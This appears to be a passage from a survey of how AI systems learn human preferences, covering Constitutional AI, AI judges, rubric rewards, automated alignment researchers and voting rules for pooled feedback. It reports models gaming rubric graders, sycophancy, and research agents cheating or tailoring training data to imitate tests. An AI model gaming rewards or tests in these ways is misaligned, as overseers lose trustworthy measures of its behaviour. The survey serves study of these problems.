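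The observer knows the policy π and wants to find the reward function R, but for every reward function there is some planner that would produce π. For example, suppose p(R) = π, and let q be a planner that treats any reward as p would treat its opposite. Then q(−R) = p(R) = π. The household robot's owner, who steers round the rug, may want the rug dry and act sensibly, may want it wet and always act against their own wishes, or may want nothing and steer round it from habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every room, so more observation can't show which is right.

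Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming that the owner is trying to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann show that looking for the simplest explanation isn't enough to avoid it, because a program that does so may choose an absurd one. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only a couple of minus signs to the description, and describing an owner with no wishes requires no reward function. An accurate account of a real person, with their particular biases, is probably longer than either.

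The theorem applies only to an observer who assumes nothing about people, so it doesn't rule out learning from them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and modest ones may be enough. Ghosal and colleagues gave people a known goal and measured how well they pursued it. If people make similar errors when they pursue their own goals, these measurements rule out the owner who always acts against their own wishes.

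In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong, Bhatia and Dragan construct cases where a tiny error in an agent's model of a person leads to an arbitrarily large error in the reward it infers. They also identify conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. The usual assumption that people err at random can fail, as sycophancy shows. Raters who mistake flattery for quality all err in the same direction, so a program that expects random errors will interpret theirs as a preference for flattery.

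### Preferences and values

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people's preferences wouldn't be the right target even if a program could remove every mistake from their feedback and recover those preferences exactly. One objection is that a preference leaves out the reasons for it. An owner may prefer that a robot go round the rug because the rug was a gift, because wet wool smells, or because they promised a partner to look after it. If the partner moves out, only the promise stops mattering, and a robot that has recorded only the preference has no basis for choosing whether to change its route.

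They also doubt that all values fit on one scale. Someone may be unable to decide whether to tell a friend a painful truth or spare their feelings. If the two options had equal value, any small advantage, such as a more convenient time to talk, would settle the matter, but it often doesn't. A reward model has to give each option a number, so it can't distinguish a person torn between two serious obligations from one who is indifferent between two options.

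Theories of rational choice require preferences to be consistent, but don't determine which preferences an agent should serve. Someone can consistently prefer an assistant that confirms all their beliefs, or one that helps them cheat a neighbour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A good accountant doesn't approve false figures to please a client. Likewise, a chatbot serving as a general assistant would warn a user who plans to boil wool, even if the user would rather hear praise.

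Preferences can be useful feedback even if they are not the same as values. Developers can collect them in large numbers, and models trained on them have become more useful and, in some respects, more truthful. InstructGPT, for example, invented less information than GPT-3. Sharma and colleagues also found that people comparing answers favor truthfulness as well as agreement with the user. Standards for a role don't remove the need for preferences, because people must still choose the standards and judge whether an answer meets them, and they disagree about both.

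This defence is convincing when the gap comes from haste or ignorance, since a rater who learns that the rug will shrink will usually choose the warning. It is less convincing when an agent faces a new situation, where the right action depends on reasons that were not recorded in any comparison. Developers can collect some of these reasons by asking raters to explain their choices, but nobody can foresee every reason that will matter.

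### Helping people judge

Wen and colleagues name AI-written critiques and debate as ways to help raters, but note that few studies have tested such aids on errors that actually mislead people. With either aid, a person still makes the final judgment, whereas an AI judge can replace the person.

A *critique* points out possible faults in an answer before the rater decides. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a language model at OpenAI to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. It also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead a rater who trusted it. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

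In a *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and a person chooses between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions from the same collection of stories that Wen and colleagues used. Only the debaters had read the story, but a program marked which of their quotations came from it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Judges also did better when the debaters were more persuasive, probably because a true answer is easier to defend when an opponent can expose false claims.

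Debate therefore gives raters an opposing argument, which they lacked in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where a single model argued for its own answer. Debate may work less well where no program can verify the evidence. Judges of a political debate, for instance, would have to tell true claims from false ones themselves, which participants in the persuasion experiments could hardly do.

People can also wait to give feedback until they know the consequences. A user may rate praise for the boiling-water plan highly before washing the rug and very poorly afterwards. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version that doesn't require waiting. A language model simulates what would happen if the user followed the advice, and the rater sees the result before giving feedback. In simulated settings, such as a shop where a chatbot advises customers on what to buy, models trained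 this way served users' interests better than models trained on immediate feedback. Human participants also did better with advice from these models.

Simulated consequences of an answer are only as accurate as the model that produces them. Real consequences may take years to appear or may affect someone who never rates the answer. Knowing the result can also lead a rater to give a low rating to good advice that happened to turn out badly.

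## Can written principles or AI judges replace human feedback?

Critiques, debates and simulated consequences all leave the final choice to a person. Developers can instead let a language model choose, using written instructions about what makes an answer good. Such a judge can compare the praise and the warning about the wool rug in seconds, and can make thousands of such comparisons an hour. People then do less of the judging during training, but they must first write the instructions and check whether the judge applies them properly.

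### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without asking people which answers were harmful. The researchers wrote a separate set of 16 principles for each of the two training stages and called the principles a constitution.

The first stage starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which answers a question designed to provoke a harmful reply. The program picks a principle at random and prompts the model to criticise its answer, then rewrite it. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The model's critique describes this as an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal, and its new answer advises the user not to do it. The program repeats the critique and rewrite four times for each question. Researchers then train a fresh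 language model to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the rewritten answers were still usually less harmful than the originals. With large models, leaving out the critique made almost no difference. Bai and colleagues kept it because it may show people some of the model's reasoning.

In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each question. A judge model compares them using a principle, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say, and assigns each answer a probability of being the better one. If the first answer gets 70%, the reward model is trained to score it log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, higher than the second. The rest of the procedure is ordinary RLHF, with AI comparisons in place of human ones. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning from AI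 feedback* (RLAIF).

Bai and colleagues found that large judge models chose between two answers more accurately when they reasoned step by step first, but their probabilities then moved close to 0% or 100%. A probability of 99% implies a reward gap of 4.6 between the answers, and chatbots trained on such gaps gave more extreme answers. The researchers therefore kept the probabilities between 40% and 60%, which limits the gap to 0.41.

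Crowdworkers found the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human judgments of harm, and it hardly ever evaded a question. Part of this advantage may come from a change in instructions. Crowdworkers in the final test were told to prefer refusals that gave reasons over evasive ones, but those who supplied the older human judgments were not told this and probably rewarded evasion.

People also contributed more than two short lists of principles. AI feedback replaced only human judgments about harm. People still wrote 42,496 of the provocative questions and made all 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, about 43% of the comparisons used to train the reward model.

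With too much training, the chatbot became harsh or added stock reassurances that the user was "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. Making a similar change with human feedback would have meant collecting new comparisons.

### AI and human feedback compared

Lee, Phatale and colleagues compared human and AI feedback more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained copies of a small Google model, PaLM 2 XS, on the same pairs of answers, using either the original human choices or choices made by a much larger version of PaLM 2. Human evaluators then compared the results without knowing which kind of feedback had produced them. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the first model in each row.

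| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between AI and human feedback in the table is statistically significant. In a third task, evaluators rated answers to provocative questions one at a time. They judged 88% of the answers harmless after training on AI feedback, 76% after training on human feedback and 64% before either kind of training.

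The larger model agreed with human choices on 78% of the pairs of summaries. People agreed with each other 73–77% of the time, but this comparison probably makes the model look better than it is, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human rater had been confident. Agreement fell to 63% when the judge was as small as the model being trained. Judges also tended to favour an answer because of its position, so the program queried the judge about each pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. For example, if a judge gives an answer an 80% chance of being better when it is shown first and 40% when it is shown second, the program records 60%.

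Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model. The judge scores each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the program averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. This avoids relying on a reward model that has seen only early answers. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from ordinary AI feedback with the same small judge. In helpful dialogue, a model improved even when the judge was an exact copy of its starting version.

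These models are now old, and the experiment used tasks that most people can judge. It showed that AI choices could replace crowdworkers' choices on such tasks. It could not show that the crowdworkers had chosen well, because success was also measured by human approval.

### Grading against a rubric

A doctor who reads two answers about chest pain may prefer one for reasons that a single choice doesn't record. With *rubric rewards*, an expert instead writes a list of criteria for each question, and a model checks every answer against the list. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward as

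reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and the avoidance of a known pitfall 0.9.

Suppose an expert uses these weights for a question about removing a stain from a wool rug.

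| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to blot the stain with cool water | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids recommending boiling water | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Says to test a hidden corner first | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Mentions professional cleaners | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The long answer ends by recommending a boiling rinse, which would ruin the rug, but it scores higher because it covers more points. After seeing the bad answer, the expert could easily fix this by raising the weight on avoiding boiling water above 1.0. But an expert who never imagined a boiling rinse wouldn't have written that criterion at all.

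Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and science questions. Language models wrote most of the rubrics from reference answers, with 7 to 20 criteria in each. In the best version, the judge read the rubric and gave a single overall rating, so nobody had to choose exact weights for the criteria. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, the model trained this way scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's ratings without a rubric. The gain was 7% on a multiple-choice science test.

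The smaller figure, from the multiple-choice test, is the safer guide to what the model learned because that test has known answers. GPT-4o-mini judged both the training answers and the HealthBench answers, so some of the gain on HealthBench may come from learning what this judge scores highly.

In another experiment, the researchers compared rubrics from different sources. Models trained with physicians' rubrics scored 34.8% on HealthBench. Models trained with AI-written rubrics scored 35.9% when the rubrics were based on reference answers and 32.0% when they were not. An AI system could therefore write rubrics about as well as physicians, provided it had a good answer to work from.

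Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise faulty reasoning even when the final answer is right.

### How models game rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested how far such gains can be trusted. The researchers trained models on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Three leading models from different companies then checked the grades.

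Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that all three checkers rejected. With the weak grader, this share of false credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The false credits came in similar numbers from accepting answers that met only part of a criterion, treating something implied as stated, and crediting loosely related points.

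A better grader doesn't help when the rubric leaves something out. After medical training with the strong grader, the three checkers preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

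The likely reason is the same as in the rug example. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. An expert can list the facts an answer should mention more easily than all the ways it could mislead. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a safety criterion that a model can satisfy by adding a stock line about consulting a doctor. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their evidence is correlational, that they ran each training setup once, and that the checkers are AI models too.

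They also found a warning sign that needs no outside checkers. They showed the trained model the rubric, collected its answers and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. With the weak grader, this likelihood stopped rising at about the time the checkers' scores peaked, while the training reward kept climbing. Developers could use this plateau to decide when to stop training.

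Other researchers are trying to prevent the gaming. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a grader to see when a model starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to tailor its answers to a fixed list. Neither method supplies a criterion that the expert forgot. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins.

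### What people still do

People were the main authors of the principles Anthropic has published for its current models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its contributors and acknowledges reviewers from outside the company. When Anthropic released the document, it said that Claude uses it to produce training conversations, write answers that fit the document's values and rank possible answers. Fortune (2026) reports that the model still critiques and revises its own answers during training. According to a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, training also includes example answers to difficult questions and a varied set of reinforcement-learning tasks.

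Anthropic still used human feedback alongside AI feedback to train Claude Opus 4.5, according to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.5*. For the later Opus 4.7, Anthropic mentions synthetic data from other models and the aim of matching the constitution's values. These accounts don't include how many human judgments were involved, who checks Claude's rankings, or which hard cases go to people. They also concern only one company, and other developers may divide the work differently.

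Mahmoud and colleagues compared their three AI graders with medical and science experts on each criterion, and found that the graders agreed with the experts about as much as the experts agreed with one another. Lee and colleagues recommend keeping trained human experts as the standard for hard cases in fields such as medicine, law and employment, where a biased AI judge could do serious harm.

Checking matters more when the model being trained and the model judging it come from the same family. The blogger also objects, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that Claude itself did most of that model's safety evaluation. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was the first model to criticise the constitution's rule that it must obey certain absolute limits even if it considers them unethical. If a model with that objection ranks answers by the constitution, someone should check whether its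 rankings still follow the rule.

### The case for replacing human raters

Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. An AI judge can also label new answers throughout training. Written principles are easier to inspect than a large set of human comparisons. As Bai and colleagues point out, anyone can read a short list of principles and object to one, whereas nobody can read tens of thousands of comparisons and summarise what a model would learn from them.

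An AI judge applies the same instructions to every answer, whereas human raters differ and get tired, but this consistency helps only if the judge is right. Suppose that human raters each misjudge a question 20% of the time, independently. A majority of 11 raters will then be wrong only about 1% of the time. If an AI judge misreads the same 20% of questions every time, asking it 11 times won't reduce its errors, and training will teach the chatbot to exploit them. Human raters also share some errors, such as favoring flattering answers, so the advantage of using many people is smaller in practice.

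A developer can use a few careful human judgments to measure an AI judge's bias and correct for it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes work that combines many AI labels with a small set of human ones and proves that this recovers people's preferences under certain conditions. Lee and colleagues saw no benefit from combining the two, but they tried only simple methods.

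The strongest reason for using AI judges is that people can't check everything capable models produce. Wen and colleagues found that human raters with ten minutes missed many faults in programs, and a judge model could read far more code in that time. Bai and colleagues add that the judge's abilities must keep pace with those of the model it supervises, and that its aims must still match its developers'. People can test the first condition on problems with known answers. The second is harder to test on the problems where a judge would be most useful, because no person can tell whether its verdicts are right.

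AI feedback can replace much of the labour of human feedback, but the judgment behind it still comes from people. They choose the principles and write the reference answers, and people also produced the text the judge was trained on. A mistake in any of these affects every label the judge produces, while a careless human rater mislabels only a few examples.

### Automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study in which AI agents took over more of the process, including the choice of training method. The researchers gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce in other models, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model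 with it for about 30 minutes, saw the score and tried again.

The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method closed, on three to five tests. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root, so that an agent couldn't succeed by ignoring a test. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, compared with 53% under an ordinary average. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, and barred agents from copying answers from a stronger model.

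The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method to address one of seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. On deception, it closed 85% of the gap, while the human proposals closed 20% on average. But this compares the best of the agents' many attempts with the human average. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at 20%.

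Chen and colleagues don't treat even this as a direct comparison, because the people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' result was also the highest of roughly 150 scores, which makes it look better than it is. If 150 equally good methods had typical measurement errors of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average. The study shows that agents can find useful methods for about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, but not that they are better researchers than people with the same chance to experiment.

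Agents that started from a human proposal did no better than those that chose their own direction. A monitoring model found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and the researchers excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method, which could score higher by chance, and others built training data to imitate the tests.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, it found a method that used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The trial covered only the same ten faults, and Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

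Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods and people refine the best ones. They deliberately picked faults that researchers already knew how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of the remaining research has no such measure, so agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor people notice. The first version of Chen and colleagues' study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, said that an objective benchmark decided whether a fix worked, "not a fallible human". The revised version drops that phrase and refers to tests specified in advance. People had to specify those tests, and some use a language model as the grader.

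## Whose feedback counts when people disagree?

The people who write an AI judge's tests and principles may disagree about them, just as raters disagree about which of two answers is better. Developers usually pool the raters' comparisons and fit a single reward model to them. This amounts to holding a vote under a particular rule, and that rule can reject an option that most people prefer.

### How pooled comparisons become a vote

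Suppose the makers of the household robot ask many owners what it should do when a rug is in its way. It can cross the rug (A), go round it (B) or wait for instructions (C). Sixty percent of the owners are usually in a hurry and rank the options A, B, C. The other 40% worry about their rugs and rank the options B, C, A. The makers ask about each pair of options equally often.

| Comparison | Result |
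|---|---|
| A against B | 60% choose A |
| A against C | 60% choose A |
| B against C | Everyone chooses B |

A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, which averages 70%. If A's reward is set to 0, the Bradley–Terry model fits these results best with rewards of about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. It then predicts that 58% of owners will choose B over A, although only 40% do. The trained robot will therefore go round the rug (B), even though most owners would rather it went across (A).

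*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this happens generally. If there are unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and the reward model can assign any reward to each option, the fitted rewards rank the options by their average share of wins. This is a voting rule called the *Borda count*.

Going round the rug may well be the better choice, because no owner ranks it last, while 40% rank crossing last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the Borda count favours options most people can accept over options that a narrower majority prefers. Critics object that it also favours bland answers over distinctive ones. Developers who pool comparisons adopt this rule but may not know it.

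The result can also depend on which options the makers include, even if owners' preferences stay the same. If the makers leave out the option of waiting, A wins by 60% to 40%. If they keep it and add three nearly identical ways of crossing the rug, A's average falls to 54% and B's to 52%, so A wins again. This matters in practice because language models often write many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but someone must first decide how to measure similarity.

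They also note that many developers take a majority vote on each comparison before training. In the rug example, this puts A first because A wins both of its comparisons.

The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. Owners in a hurry could claim they would rather the robot waited than went round. If more than a third of them did, B's average would fall below 60% and the robot would cross the rug.

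Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and prefer answers that don't mention a grant for low-income students. Suppose the well-off make up 80% of users, and mentioning the grant lowers the benefit to each of them by 1 unit but raises it by 20 for each of the others. Mentioning the grant then raises the average benefit by 3.2, but 80% of users choose the answer without it. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

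### Learning a spread of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, *distributional preference learning*, gives each option a range of possible rewards. In one version, a network predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each option. The probability that people choose a over b is then

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This model can fit all three results in the rug example closely. Going round is always slightly better than waiting, while crossing ranges from much better than both to much worse. Crossing has the highest mean, but a cautious robot that considered the low end of each range would go round.

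The researchers tested the method on comparisons collected by Anthropic, in which some raters had been told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model's input didn't include the instruction. The method detected the conflict: the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

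They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of these prompts. A version of distributional preference learning cut this to 13.4% when it scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its range of possible scores. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without the 1st-percentile scoring, the same version favored the harmful answer for 32.1% of prompts, more often than the ordinary model did.

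The experiment used conflicting instructions rather than people with conflicting values, and it tested reward models without training chatbots on them. Developers who use the method must still decide whose view should prevail. If they score answers by the 1st percentile, 2% of people can block an answer they detest.

### Who the raters are

OpenAI used a small group of 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and a small group of raters also produced HH, the dataset Siththaranjan and colleagues used. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compare HH with PRISM and their own dataset, Community Alignment, in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

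| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Links each choice to an annotator? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median conversations per annotator | Unknown | 6 | 26 |

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models, often about the participants' values or controversial subjects. The participants all spoke English and were still disproportionately white, Western and educated. Their rankings of the models differed by region. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower in Asia. Even the most popular model among US participants was their first choice only 45% of the time when they saw it beside up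 to three others.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated panels of 100 Americans, with each panel choosing one model for everybody. Compared with representative panels, all-white panels tended to choose models that the population as a whole rated higher but non-white people rated lower.

Newer data suggest that age matters more than politics or ethnicity. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model came second among British people aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those over 54.

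Not every question divides people this way. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked 550 raters to choose between actions in everyday situations, and their tendency to favour a given trait was consistent across demographic groups. But people within a group can still disagree. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India and found wide differences in values within every country.

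A broad panel doesn't help much if the answers it compares are all alike. In the same survey, the values expressed in 21 language models' English answers matched those of only 41% of people. On average, a set of four answers sampled in the usual way included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. The researchers raised this to 60% by asking one model to write four answers that represented diverse values. Models trained on comparisons of these more varied answers could learn traditional as well as secular values, whereas training on the usual samples barely changed them. GPT-4o chose between the answers and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show how well models would learn from people's choices.

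### A reward model for each person

If owners disagree about rugs, each robot could learn its own owner's preferences. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) describes a way to do this without training a new model for every user. The method represents people's preferences as combinations of a few basic reward functions, then uses a few comparisons to build a reward function and policy for a new user. For the household robot, one basic reward function might favour speed and another might favour dry rugs, and the comparisons would be used to work out how to weigh them for a particular owner.

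Separate models for each group need less data from each person, but they rely on people in a group mostly agreeing. Differences within countries suggest that a model for each country would still serve many people badly.

Personal models could also increase flattery. Suppose half of a chatbot's users choose a flattering answer over a blunt one 80% of the time, and the other half do so 30% of the time. Together, they choose flattery 55% of the time, as in the earlier example, where training with λ at 0.2 produced a chatbot that flattered everyone 73% of the time. With separate reward models and the same λ, the second half would benefit, because they dislike flattery and would get it only 1.4% of the time. The first half would get flattery 99.9% of the time and lose almost all honest criticism.

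This calculation illustrates the risk but doesn't measure how often it occurs. *Position* (2026) is an essay that argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws. It supports serving diverse values but notes that, according to the leading proposals for doing so, constraints are needed. One such constraint would be to hold a chatbot to the same standard of accuracy for everyone, even when its tone is personalised.

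Personal models can't settle some disagreements. If two people share a home and want their robot to take different routes, it can take only one at a time.

### Choosing a voting rule openly

When one policy has to serve everyone, developers can at least choose the voting rule deliberately. *Social choice theory*, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences, covers many such rules, and four of them give different results in the rug example.

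| Rule | What it looks for | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | The highest average share of wins | Go round |
| Copeland rule | The most wins by majority vote | Cross |
| Maximal lottery | An option, or a random mix, that no alternative beats on average | Cross |
| Best for the worst-off group | The option that the least satisfied group likes most | Go round |

*Maximal lotteries* are useful when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose three equal groups rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The lottery chooses each option a third of the time. *Nash learning from human feedback* applies this idea to language models. It trains a policy against versions of itself to find one that people would prefer to any alternative at least half the time.

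Halpern and colleagues report that Nash learning has a better worst-case guarantee than a pooled reward model. When each person contributes one comparison and the rationality parameter β is large, the best answer gives people at most about β/2 times the average benefit of the answers that Nash learning selects. No other method can guarantee a smaller ratio. For a pooled reward model without a drift penalty, the worst-case ratio is at least about β.

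But if one option beats every other by majority vote, the lottery always chooses it. The robot would cross the rug every time, and the 40% would always get the result they like least. The same would happen with a majority of only 51%.

MaxMin-RLHF protects minorities by training the policy to better satisfy whichever group it serves worst. This gives a group of 1% as much power as one of 99%, and the result depends on how developers divide people into groups. The method also requires comparing groups' satisfaction, but pairwise choices don't measure satisfaction on a common scale. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that such methods make the voting rule more explicit, but that some of this work is not yet settled practice.

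Better data would give developers more rules to choose from when combining people's feedback. If choices split evenly between two answers, everyone may be nearly indifferent, or half may strongly prefer one answer and half the other. One comparison per person can't distinguish these cases. Halpern and colleagues describe conditions under which two comparisons per person can distinguish them, provided the dataset records which comparisons came from the same person.

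### Asking the public about principles

People can also vote on the principles an AI judge applies. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. The organizers sought a sample roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants used Polis, an online platform for public discussion, to vote on proposed rules or add their own. The resulting public constitution only partly matched Anthropic's.

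In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) used constitutional AI to train a model on the public's principles. They report that it showed less bias on nine social dimensions without doing worse at its tasks, which is evidence that public input needn't make a model less capable. But low scores on bias tests don't show that the model behaves as participants wanted on subjects where they disagreed with Anthropic. People outside the United States had no vote, and a minority within the country could still be outvoted on every rule it cared about.

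OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started with examples instead of principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each prompt, and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

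An average agreement rate of 80% can hide a minority who usually disagree. For example, 90% of people might agree with the rankings 85% of the time while the other 10% agree only 35% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that its ranking model had already learned from human preferences, which probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules.

Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The reviewers had reasons to look beyond the rankings, since someone judging one political answer can't see the effect of sending similar answers to millions of people. But the public's role was advisory, because the company chose the prompts, made the final decisions and didn't check the final proposals with participants.

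In 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still named collective alignment as a form of public feedback the company was investing in. The 2025 study also raised the possibility of several default settings, each reflecting a different set of values. That could protect minorities better than a single default, but someone would have to decide which sets of values to offer and what to prohibit in all of them.
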